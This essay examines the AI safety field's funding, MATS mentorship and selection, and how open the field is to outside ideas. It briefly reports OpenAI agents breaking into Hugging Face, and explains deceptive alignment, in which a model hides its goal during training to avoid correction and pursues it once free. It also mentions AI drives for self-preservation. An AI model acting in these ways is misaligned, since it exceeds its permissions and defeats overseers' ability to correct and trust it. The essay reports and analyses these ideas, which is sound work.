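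The total value of the fund, the employees' pledges and the matching shares moves with the share price. It was about $156 billion on 19 November and $144 billion four days later. The difference is more than six times what all the funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026. Little of the total may reach AI safety, since most of it has no assigned cause. Donors can also leave money indefinitely in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no required annual payout. KSL quotes the historian Benjamin Soskis, who says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

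The expectation of money has already changed what people do. In September 2026 Coefficient began looking for founders to start new safety organisations, offering between $200,000 and more than $200 million depending on their stage. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants, grew from 6 to 20 staff in six months and plans to reach about 50. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the new organisation Resolution gives the growth of safety funding as one reason to be more ambitious. People also expanded in anticipation of money from FTX, which then collapsed, and a fall in AI shares could leave many of those expanding now in a similar position.

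Losing funding when AI shares fall would be especially bad for groups that investigate AI companies. Redwood helped examine how OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and a grant from a Facebook fortune made that work possible. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that if such work came to depend on AI shares, its budget would shrink whenever the industry got into trouble, which is when people would need it most.

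### One large donor or several

Campos and Schiff argue in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was able to express "its strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels" because it had made $330 million in grants by 2023. Many organisations received around 80% of their budget from it. An adviser to wealthy donors recalled strategy meetings at which organisations asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. If that is common, the foundation can narrow the field without rejecting any proposals, because researchers will not propose what they expect it to dislike.

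The same adviser argues that two Coefficient Givings would be better than one twice the size, since a larger budget does not help a project that the only large donor has rejected. He admits that the advisory business and fund he runs would benefit from new donors, but the argument is sound, though limited. Suppose each donor has a 30% chance of recognising and funding a good but unusual project. A larger budget does not raise that chance, but with two donors who judge independently, the chance that at least one funds the project is 1 − 0.7² = 51%.

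Having more donors also creates more chances for a mistake. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, the project gets money 10% of the time with one donor, 19% with two and 79% with fifteen. A second donor adds 21 percentage points to the good project's chances and nine to the harmful one's, but the balance worsens as the number of donors grows. This favors having a few large donors who compare their assessments. It is a weaker argument for having only one, because a single donor can also make a disputed decision. Critics of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 say that it sped up the race to build advanced AI. Campos and Schiff report the counterargument that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere.

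Coefficient's defenders can say that it funds a range of approaches. In his letter, Berger says the foundation has no single theory of how to make AI go well, and he warns his staff against treating recipients "almost like subcontractors". One of its grantmakers reported that when the technical team tripled in size, its spending grew nearly as fast and the value of the average grant stayed about the same. If so, some good projects had gone unfunded because nobody had time to review them, not because the foundation disliked their ideas, and splitting the same few grantmakers between two foundations would not have helped.

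The history of Resolution supports both sides. In 2025 the foundation set a high bar for new approaches to aligning superintelligence, and in 2026 it made its largest safety grant to Resolution, which works partly on alignment theory. Resolution says this is because AI models can now make real progress on such theory. A large donor can evidently change its mind when the evidence changes, but some researchers needed money before then. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that four people with small budgets of their own gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged into Resolution. Manifund was raising money and naturally picked a success, so this example doesn't show that most small grants turn out this way. It does show that a second donor can help start work that the first is not ready to fund.

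The calculation assumes that the donors judge independently, but they are less independent than the number of names in Manifund's table suggests. Moskovitz's fortune provides most of Coefficient's money and $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Tallinn pays for the rest of that round and has offered $10 million to Lightcone Commons. The manager of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund advises the safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, another donor in the table. The OpenAI Foundation is wealthy enough to become a funder of Coefficient's size, but its staff already include a former Coefficient programme leader and the former head of Schmidt's safety programme.

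## What mentors and training programmes pass on

Donors also pay for the courses and fellowships through which many newcomers enter AI safety. The Coefficient Giving team that funds such programmes gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Mentors on these programmes could pass on their own agendas, so that fellows continue the mentors' work. Or they could pass on judgement, the ability to tell a promising question from a poor one, and some fellows should then decide that their mentors are on the wrong track. In the urn model, newcomers follow the crowd and the founders' early luck becomes permanent. Teaching judgement is the obvious way to prevent this, while teaching agendas would make it worse.

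### From a reading group to a job

Newcomers often start with an introductory course, or with a university reading group that follows the course's reading list. The best-known course was AI Safety Fundamentals, now BlueDot Impact. Some then attend a bootcamp, where they practise training and examining neural networks. Those who join a mentored fellowship spend about three months on a research project, and the resulting paper and reference help them get a job or a grant.

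Asya, who works on the Coefficient team, collected eight career stories from people she thinks do important work. One is about Adam, who joined a reading group at Harvard and made most of his close friends there. At a retreat he met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, and he then did a fellowship called MATS at Redwood. He took time off from his degree and has worked at Redwood since. The retreat may have influenced his choice of topic as much as the fellowship did.

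Chris Clay looked up 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships and found that only 12.4% had done another AI safety fellowship beforehand. For MATS the figure was 15.1%, and the programme's strongest links were with AI Safety Camp, the ARENA bootcamp and SPAR, a remote mentoring programme.

In 2023 Asya's team asked 329 people what had most influenced their careers. A quarter listed a university group among their top four influences, and 11% listed the writing of Yudkowsky, a founder of the field. Only 2% listed MATS, which was still new, and 2% listed the online version of AI Safety Fundamentals, the best-known course. Yudkowsky's essays had apparently mattered more than that course to people already in the field. But the team was evaluating its own grants, and it surveyed people who already worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. The survey cannot show how many others took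 the same courses and lost interest.

### How MATS chooses its mentors

Stanford students started MATS, now the largest technical fellowship. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, that summer's cohort had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The staff are not experts in every branch of the field, so they rely on what MATS calls a "chain of trust". The staff pick advisers, the advisers assess prospective mentors, the mentors pick fellows, and the fellows often pick their own projects.

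For the winter of 2024–25, MATS staff invited about 30 advisers to help choose mentors, and 12 were available. Eighty-seven researchers applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but the cohort was only about 80. The advisers rated applicants from 1 to 10, mostly in their own areas of expertise. MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged at least 7. It also took some who averaged between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly because it suspected its advisers of bias.

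| Track | Applied to be mentors | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Share of fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 31% |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 22% |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 23% |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10% |
| Agency, which includes agent foundations | 15 | 6 | 40% | 13% |

Interpretability did badly in the selection of mentors. MATS says that it deliberately reduced the subject's share, and that 52% of fellows' presentations had featured interpretability a year earlier. Six of the advisers worked on interpretability and six on control or related testing, so they don't seem to have simply voted for their own subjects. Only one worked on agent foundations, yet the agency track's share of mentors (16%) almost matched its share of applicants (17%). MATS gave extra weight to specialists' ratings in some neglected areas, which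 may have helped the agency track.

The mix had changed again by January 2026, when MATS's co-director Ryan Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that evaluations made up 27% of the programme, interpretability 26% and agency 12%. These figures may not measure quite the same thing as the earlier ones, but they suggest that interpretability's fall was a correction rather than the start of a long decline.

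One reader complained that statistics about unnamed advisers did not let outsiders check whose judgement MATS was trusting. MATS had promised the advisers anonymity to get honest ratings, but it later named the ten who agreed to be identified. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, was a MATS fellow in early 2023 and was helping to choose its mentors less than two years later. Others, such as Shlegeris and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, have been MATS mentors. MATS disregarded advisers' ratings of themselves, but colleagues who admire one another's work could still keep one another on as mentors by rating one another highly.

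### How fellows get their projects

An unsigned analysis of data from MATS (2026) describes how the programme selected from about 2,200 applicants for the summer of 2026. A language model screened the applicants and scored those who passed. Roughly the top 600 could then apply to "streams", each a mentor or group of mentors with a shared agenda. The streams ranked their applicants, and about 120 people received offers.

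MATS's scoring of applicants favoured people whose research already resembled the mentors'. According to MATS, the score for experimental research gave 50% of the weight to research skills, 35% to technical skills and 15% to soft skills. The research component was then multiplied by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to their chosen streams, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. An applicant with 80 out of 100 on every component would therefore score 80 if their experience was directly relevant, but 0.5 × 0.6 × 80 + 0.5 × 80 = 64 if it was distant. This is sensible for a project that lasts about three months, but many fellows' research therefore resembles their mentors' before they arrive.

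Fellows' freedom to choose their research varies a lot by stream. In summer 2026, a cybersecurity stream assigned the direction of each project and left fellows to decide how to pursue it. In agent foundations, Abram Demski aimed to agree a topic with each fellow by the second week. A large joint stream began with dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere pitching projects. Fellows had about a week to try some out before stating their preferences, and could also pitch their own. Choosing among these projects is good practice in judgement, but senior researchers proposed most of them.

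MATS has also tried to teach judgement directly. MATS's *Winter 2024* reports that the programme replaced an existing alignment course with its own curriculum on "key safety cruxes", the disputed questions that the case for an agenda depends on. But Kidd admits that selection puts little weight on broad knowledge, mainly because mentors don't necessarily want it. He thinks this may be a weakness, though seminars and contact between streams partly make up for it.

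Employers may discourage independent judgement more than mentors do. MATS interviewed 31 research leaders and hiring managers about the kinds of people they needed. Most wanted what Kidd calls "iterators", who advance an existing line of experiments. Hardly anyone was hiring "connectors", who turn theoretical arguments into new research programmes, because the good ones usually lead organisations already. So a fellow who wants a job has a reason to get good at advancing someone else's agenda, whatever their mentor teaches.

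### Where the alumni went

By January 2026 MATS had 446 alumni, and Kidd said 80% had found permanent work in AI safety, including some independent researchers living on grants. Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the fellows in his wider sample worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. He described his figures as quick and partly subjective.

MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. Asked how the programme had helped, 32 people mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Skill was the most common single answer, but the other three together had more than twice as many mentions, which fits the written summary's claim that connections and credentials dominate. For many alumni, MATS seems to have been a way to become known and trusted as well as a place to learn.

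The survey's employment figures are less reliable. In the most recent cohort, 94% of respondents reportedly worked at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies. Both figures can hardly be true if each person has one main employer. Responding was also voluntary, and successful alumni were probably more willing to respond.

Even a perfect survey of alumni could not show what they would have done without MATS. In a forum comment, Kidd wrote that many rejected applicants were very proficient, and that some already had research experience in AI safety. Many successful applicants would presumably have entered the field anyway. The survey recorded publications, funding and types of employer, which are weak evidence of whether alumni kept their mentors' agendas.

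Some alumni started their own research agendas. Kidd names Jesse Hoogland, who co-founded Timaeus; Paul Riechers of the interpretability group Simplex; and Hobbhahn, who founded the evaluation organisation Apollo Research. These examples show that mentored fellows do not always become imitators, but three out of 446 alumni are too few to show how often they do.

### The spread of one idea

The history of one idea shows what mentors can pass on. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what happens if training produces a system that pursues a goal of its own. Training adjusts a neural network until it scores well on a measure its designers chose. The network may do this by searching through possible plans for one that meets some internal objective. They call such a network a "mesa-optimiser". Matching the designers'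 measure to what people want is the "outer alignment" problem, and matching the network's internal objective to that measure is the "inner alignment" problem.

In an example Hubinger gave on the podcast AXRP (2021), designers put a green arrow at the end of each small maze and reward a model for reaching the end. The model might learn to seek either the end of the maze or the arrow, and would behave the same way in training. If the designers then give it a larger maze with the arrow in the middle, it might go skilfully to the arrow instead of the end. A more worrying possibility is "deceptive alignment", in which a model whose goal is the arrow recognises that it is in training, goes to the end of the maze so that nobody changes its goal, and heads for arrows once it is free to.

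The paper came from the field's oldest circles. One of its five authors, Scott Garrabrant, worked at MIRI. Hubinger had interned at OpenAI under Paul Christiano and was a research fellow at MIRI by 2021. The acknowledgements include Christiano, Demski, Rob Bensinger and Stuart Armstrong, so people on both sides of the 2016 dispute over MIRI's research had helped with it. The paper was also meant to give the field a vocabulary, and it ends with a glossary, which must have made the idea easier to teach.

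Mentorship then helped to spread the idea of deceptive alignment. Kidd thinks Hubinger was probably the most influential connector at MATS. After his fellowship there in 2023, Hobbhahn concluded that deceptive alignment was the biggest problem in the field and that nobody was building evaluations for it, so he founded Apollo. By January 2026 Kidd was warning that not knowing what deceptive alignment is could badly hurt an application to some streams, and he advised applicants to learn the basics from a BlueDot course. The idea has become central enough that applicants to some streams are expected to know it before they are trained, even if they never read the original paper.

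Kidd had doubts about parts of it. He told The Cognitive Revolution that current AI systems looked messier than the "old Evan Hubinger paradigm" implied, more like collections of habits triggered by particular situations. He knew of few cases, if any, in which training alone had produced sustained, coherent deception. He also pointed to a rival account by Alex Turner, another MATS mentor. So people at MATS could learn the idea without having to believe it, but those who doubted that models had hidden goals were still working on the question the paper had raised. Mentors may therefore influence the questions fellows ask more than the answers they accept.

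### Deference and apprenticeship

If newcomers defer to their mentors, agreement in the field becomes weaker evidence that an idea is good. Suppose 11 mentors each train ten people, and everyone has a 60% chance of judging an agenda correctly. If all 121 people judge independently, the majority will be right about 99% of the time. If every trainee adopts their mentor's opinion, the majority will be right only about 75% of the time, because only the 11 mentors' judgments are independent.

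In defence of mentorship, Kidd argues that training a researcher often requires an apprenticeship, because so much of the relevant knowledge is hard to write down. Researchers have to judge whether a surprising result is a bug, which experiment to run next and when to give up. Every science passes on such skills by having beginners work beside experienced people, and beginners who rejected all advice would learn very little. Nanda tries to select for this kind of judgement by asking applicants to spend ten hours investigating anything they find interesting and then present the results.

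I find the reply convincing about how fellows learn, but it doesn't show that their deference ends.

 

Mentors' ratings of their fellows can't settle this either. According to MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment". But a single factor explains 60–70% of the variation in these ratings, because mentors who rate a fellow highly on one quality tend to rate them highly on all of them. A fellow who thinks well and a fellow who agrees with the mentor could therefore get similar scores.

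Supervisors can also discourage newcomers from using certain methods. In *Studying People to Study AI* (August 2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues reported on how researchers in AI safety and ethics regard studies with human participants, such as interviews and behavioural experiments. They surveyed 93 researchers, most of them recruited through a conference on safe and ethical AI, and interviewed 17. Three of the team then sorted the interviewees' comments into themes.

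Seven interviewees were students, and four of them described resistance from supervisors or institutions. One student's mentors opposed working with human participants. Two others said their institutions or leaders did not see the value of such research. The fourth, whose adviser cared mainly about benchmarks, planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the doctorate look like ordinary AI research.

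These accounts show that supervisors can narrow what students try, but not how often they do. People who volunteered for an interview were probably already keen on human studies, and everyone on the research team had conducted such studies. The adviser who cared about benchmarks was a conventional computer scientist who wanted to build human-level AI, so this student's experience is weak evidence about programmes like MATS.

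Some of the discouragement may also have been good advice. On a scale from 0 to 4, survey respondents rated lack of time as the biggest barrier to human studies, at 2.6, followed by lack of funding at 2.3. Damage to their careers scored only 0.9. One interviewee said a computational paper cost under $1,000, while another had planned a human study that would have cost $300,000. Technical researchers also saw value in human studies. Bo and colleagues estimate that, for serious present-day risks, technical researchers rated human methods about 0.4 points more useful than the alternatives, compared with 0.7 points among researchers who study AI's effects on society.

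### Paying for training or for research

Asya favours training mainly because it multiplies a researcher's effort. Someone who persuades an equally talented friend to enter the field for life has nearly doubled their own contribution. When she joined the foundation in 2021, she divided her time between technical grants and training, and came to think that training did several times as much good, perhaps ten times. She thinks the gap is smaller now because technical research offers better opportunities than it did then. She has no rigorous way to compare the two, and she is judging her own team's grants.

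The size of the multiplier depends on what would have happened without the training. Suppose a researcher gives up three months to train someone who then works in the field for ten years. If the trainee would never have entered the field otherwise, the gain is 120 months of work. If the trainee would have entered a year later anyway, the gain is 12 months. If the trainee takes a job that would otherwise have gone to someone 2% less productive, the gain is only 2.4 months, which is less than the researcher gave up.

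The last case may become more common. Kidd estimates that the field grows by about 25% a year and applications to MATS by around 50%. If both rates continued for four years, there would be about twice as many applicants per job as there are now. But he reports that employers have money and vacancies and struggle to find people who are strong enough. If that is right, programmes that make a few people much better will help more than programmes that produce many more adequate candidates.

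A commenter on a MATS retrospective also questioned whether a training programme should improve the skills of future AI company staff. The companies could afford to train these people themselves. Direct research also recruits people, since newcomers who see a striking result learn that there is useful work to do. Training adds research effort, but if a mentor's agenda is wrong and the trainee merely copies it, the trainee's ten years of work go into the same mistake.

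### Telling imitation from selection

Alumni may work on their mentors' topics because they learned to imitate their mentors, or because the mentors chose people who already shared their interests. To separate these explanations, MATS would need to record applicants' research interests before they know which mentor will take them, then follow both accepted and rejected applicants.

The cut-off at 600 applicants would make a poor natural experiment, because streams almost never ranked the lowest-scoring people who got past it. Those just above the line were therefore hardly more likely to become fellows than those just below. The 63 or so people on the waiting list would make a better comparison. Applications have explained only 8–34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort, so luck probably plays a large part in who gets the last offer and who comes first on the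 waiting list.

Suppose 80% of an interpretability mentor's fellows still work on interpretability three years later. If 75% of comparable people on the waiting list do too, the mentor mostly chose people who would have worked on it anyway. If only 40% do, the mentor probably changed what many fellows worked on. With about 120 fellows and 63 people on the waiting list, chance could easily produce a difference of up to 15 percentage points, so MATS would have to combine several cohorts.

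Even a large difference would not show whether fellows had learned to judge research or only to prefer the kind their mentor does. MATS could test this by asking fellows, before and after the programme, to predict the results of unpublished experiments from several agendas. Fellows who had gained judgement would predict more accurately across all the agendas, including their mentor's, while those who had only absorbed their mentor's agenda would become more optimistic about it and no better at predicting the rest.

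## How far the field is closed to outside ideas

People outside the field can correct mistakes that newcomers copy from their mentors, if the two groups read and argue with each other. Critics say that AI safety researchers ignore outsiders or keep them from getting a hearing. But specialisation can also make a field look closed, even without hostility to outsiders. Cardiologists, for example, rarely write papers with dermatologists.

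### How the community produces knowledge

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying AI safety in 2022 to describe the field's epistemic culture, meaning its everyday ways of producing knowledge. They published the result in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. Ahmed said in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that they first looked at who FTX's Future Fund was paying. They also asked people what working on alignment meant and how they would know they were making progress. According to Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, they examined four activities: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

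Career advice in AI safety comes largely from 80,000 Hours, a website that grew out of effective altruism. It tells readers to look for problems that are important, tractable and neglected, and lists jobs that fit. Ahmed thinks AI safety no longer counts as neglected because so much money goes into it. Recruits also tend to read the same few books, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*.

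The choice of question can decide what a survey's answers seem to show. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 AI researchers to take a survey that asked, among other things, how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Half of those who answered gave 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions, objecting that many were written from an existential-risk perspective (Scientific American, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). When a University College London team instead let more than 4,000 researchers say in their own words what worried them most, only 3% put existential risk first (RAI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*).

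These results are compatible, since someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about a lesser harm that seems certain. But anyone who saw only the first survey would get a very different idea of what AI researchers worry about.

Much of the community's research appears on forums without peer review, and others build on it within days. Ahmed attributes the hurry to a sense of urgency that, according to *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, the community keeps reproducing. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years have little patience for slow checking, and the unchecked work may include the forecasts behind their urgency.

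The research describes the community well but can't show how closed it is, because anyone who starts from one donor's list of grants will find people who know each other. Ahmed and her colleagues also chose not to study other communities in the same depth. Economists and string theorists have their own favourite books, jargon and friendships too. Ahmed found most of the people she interviewed earnest, and not all of them considered themselves effective altruists.

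### Votes, reviews and prizes

On LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, readers vote posts up or down, and popular posts stay visible for longer. These votes also count toward the author's "karma", and members with more karma cast stronger votes.

Suppose 100 people read a post that criticises a central idea. Twenty are long-standing members whose votes count six times as much as a newcomer's. The newcomers vote 50 to 30 for the post, and the long-standing members vote 15 to 5 against it. The post gets 50 + 5 × 6 = 80 points in favour and 30 + 15 × 6 = 120 against. Although 55 of the 100 readers voted for it, it ends up at −40, and few people will see it after that.

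Giving long-standing members' votes more weight makes sense if they are better judges. They may well be better at spotting arguments refuted years ago, but they have also had years to get used to the community's assumptions. LessWrong lets readers vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, so they can reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject. Its members also made Karnofsky's 2012 criticism of MIRI their most upvoted article, which an echo chamber would be unlikely to do. But Karnofsky was already well known to many of them, and he wrote at great length in a style they admired.

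Less prominent critics have had worse experiences. In *An Anecdote*, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum complains of having to wait at least five days between posts because of negative karma, mostly from one comment about the irony of debating AI rights while people still contest basic human rights. One user's complaint is weak evidence, and the comment may have been off topic. More seriously, Kemp's co-author reports in *Luke Kemp and I just published a paper which criticises existential risk* that some people in the community had reached the same criticisms independently but asked not to be named. There is no way to tell how many people did this or whether their fear was justified, but votes don't measure opinions that people are unwilling to express.

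The forums could easily test for favouritism by hiding authors' names on a random half of new posts for a day. If posts by well-known authors scored much higher with the names showing, readers would be voting partly on who wrote them.

The Alignment Forum is harder to join. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, people become members by earning "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good alignment research on LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough. A professor with relevant results would first have to spend time building a reputation on a website that colleagues may never have heard of.

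LessWrong also holds an annual review, in which members nominate posts that are at least a year old, write assessments of them and vote again. The delay improves on ordinary voting because a year later people know whether they used the idea. In a field with few journals, the review helps identify important work, as prizes and citation counts do elsewhere. But it leaves out anyone who quit the forum because they found its assumptions implausible. The winning posts also gain new readers, which makes them more prominent still.

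In a prize contest, a sponsor chooses the question and appoints the judges, but a stranger with no references can win, which is less true of most grants. A list of contests on the EA Forum includes $250,000 for SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks, and $25,000 for essays on automating wisdom and philosophy. The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) set aside about $200,000 for ways of using AI to build trustworthy knowledge bases, with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 and possible further funding for winners.

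A prize contest pays only its winners. If 50 equally good entrants compete for $50,000, each can expect to win $1,000 on average for what may be a month's work. People who were going to work on the question anyway will enter, as will people who want the judges to notice them. A sceptic with a job elsewhere has little reason to enter, so a contest open to everyone may still draw most of its entries from people who already accept its premise.

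### The quarrel between safety and ethics

Among outsiders, researchers in AI ethics have most often complained of being ignored. They study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the mistreatment of workers. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Many ethics researchers, who might have welcomed a pause, criticised the letter for dwelling on speculative dangers while companies were already doing harm.

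*Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collects the complaints that AI ethics and AI safety researchers make about each other. Ethics researchers share Gebru's complaint about money, and they regard the safety community as a homogeneous group of well-off people who overlook harms unlikely to affect them. Safety researchers complain that their critics dismiss catastrophic risks with insults instead of arguments and call large language models "spicy autocorrect".

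According to Bristow and colleagues, the quarrel comes partly from disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. People who think this is probable will want to spend money differently from people who think it is nearly impossible, even if they listen carefully to each other. Bristow and colleagues also think the division into two camps is a caricature. Both groups distrust technology companies and want regulation, and many researchers fit neither stereotype.

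### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the divide between the two fields. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched any of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. The keywords matched many irrelevant papers, so they used a language model to identify each paper's main topic, which left 6,442 papers. They labelled papers that matched only safety keywords "pure safety", those that matched only ethics keywords "pure ethics", and the remaining 9.5% "mixed". They labelled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers.

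Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. If people had chosen co-authors at random, about half would have. So the divide is real, but smaller than it looks from the 83.1% figure alone.

The published figure of 83.1% was calculated with only two groups, safety and ethics, although 51% of these authors were mixed. It is unclear what happened to the mixed authors in the calculation. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay within their own camp. For each link between the camps, there must then be 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 links within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. That puts 4.91 of every 5.91 links within a camp, or 83.1%, which is exactly the published figure.

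Roytburg and Miller probably put each mixed author in whichever camp matched more of that person's work, rather than leaving mixed authors out. Without mixed authors, no link would cross the divide, because by their definitions a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together. If they did assign mixed authors this way, about half the people in the two camps have used the vocabulary of both. They released their code and data with the version published in 2026, so somebody could check this.

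The labels themselves also create some of the separation. Suppose two people write a safety paper together, and each then writes one more paper with somebody else, with a coin toss deciding whether it is about safety or ethics. At least half of each person's papers are about safety, so neither can be labelled mainly an ethics researcher, and their link can't count as one between the two fields. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among authors, but this doesn't remove the problem, because the original labels came from the same papers that created the links.

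Roytburg and Miller's abstract also reports that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics, but their results are about people rather than papers. The 5% of researchers with the most co-authors, about 230 people, lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect everybody else in almost any academic network, and the divide between safety and ethics adds less than two percentage points to the figure.

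A better measure is how often one researcher can reach another through a chain of co-authors.

| Longest chain allowed | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Shuffling the researchers' labels would raise the figure from 16.9% to 21.5%, so safety and ethics researchers are somewhat further apart than they would be by chance. But within five steps, an ethics researcher is more likely to reach a safety researcher than another ethics researcher. Ethics looks more like many small groups that seldom work together than like a rival camp.

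The study also leaves out preprints (papers posted before peer review), journals and forums, so most of what MIRI and LessWrong produced is missing. Its safety keywords include "robustness", "jailbreaking" and "validation", which many engineers study without any connection to effective altruism. The study therefore measures a division within academic AI research much better than how closed the original safety community is.

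### Which harms the papers name

In *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. They found 2,182 papers on safety and 4,226 on ethics. The yearly number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it passed the number of ethics papers.

Only 11.3% of the safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of the ethics papers. Much of this gap comes from Silva and Oduro's definitions. They defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, which guaranteed a high figure for the ethics papers. They also did not count catastrophic risk by itself as a social harm, so a paper on preventing human extinction could count as mentioning no harm to people.

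Their evidence about race is stronger because part of it does not depend on how they classified the papers. They found 254 papers that focused on race, only three of which described the harm in the language of safety. Some of the others had found that two safety methods, toxicity filters and alignment training, harm speakers of African American English, but the researchers presented this work as ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

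Silva and Oduro explain this with the philosopher Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought treats the prosperous white man as representative of all humanity. A more mundane explanation is that authors use the words their likely reviewers expect. Either explanation could be true, and in both cases an engineer who searches only for safety papers will miss evidence that a safety filter works badly for some of its users.

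Only 28 of the safety papers in the study were mainly about AI control, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks, fewer than even agent foundations, which had 37. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training together made up 72% of the safety papers. Silva and Oduro are surprised that a movement so worried about catastrophe publishes so little about it. But each paper could have only one main subject, so an interpretability paper written to help detect deception counted as interpretability. The study also did not cover preprints, company reports or forum posts, where much research on catastrophic risks appears.

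In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that AI safety research is broader than its reputation suggests. They searched two large indexes of mostly peer-reviewed work, followed references from 11 influential papers, and sorted the resulting 383 papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, such as an AI resisting correction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that treating AI safety as a matter of existential risk will put off engineers who could help, and make people who doubt that risk oppose safety measures in general.

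Most peer-reviewed work on making AI safe probably has nothing to do with extinction, as the review claims. But its search included every word beginning with "robust", which was bound to turn up a lot of ordinary engineering, and it excluded LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The search ended in November 2023, before most of the growth that Silva and Oduro found. The review shows that people outside the original community do plenty of safety research, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count as part of the field, but it doesn't show whether the original community reads any of that research.

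### Who knows the vocabulary

If the field were closed, even experts in nearby fields might not know its central ideas. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. Among respondents, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence (Omohundro's argument about self-protection) or had heard only the name. Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but that is the share who said they knew it at least fairly well.

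In the same survey, 41% of respondents had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning courses, and 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the principle behind much of machine learning. Experts evidently don't know a lot of their own field's vocabulary, so their ignorance of a safety term is less damning than it sounds. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. For example, 51% of respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

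Field suggests that some people are sceptical of AI safety because they don't know its literature. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The causation could also run the other way, since people who find the risks silly have little reason to read about them. Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts, three of which warned about advanced technology, and their opinions barely changed. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so it could have detected only a large change. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that explaining the terms to sceptics would change their minds.

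### Doing without journals

Safety researchers had good reasons to publish outside journals. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer, a publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, that academics had long regarded the subject as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. By Zollman's logic, the isolation may even have helped.

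Speed is the other main reason. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time the model it describes may be outdated. Peer review in computer science is also often bad, because reviewers are overworked and unpaid, and some hand the job to ChatGPT. Most machine learning researchers now post preprints before review, so safety researchers are less unusual in doing this than they were ten years ago.

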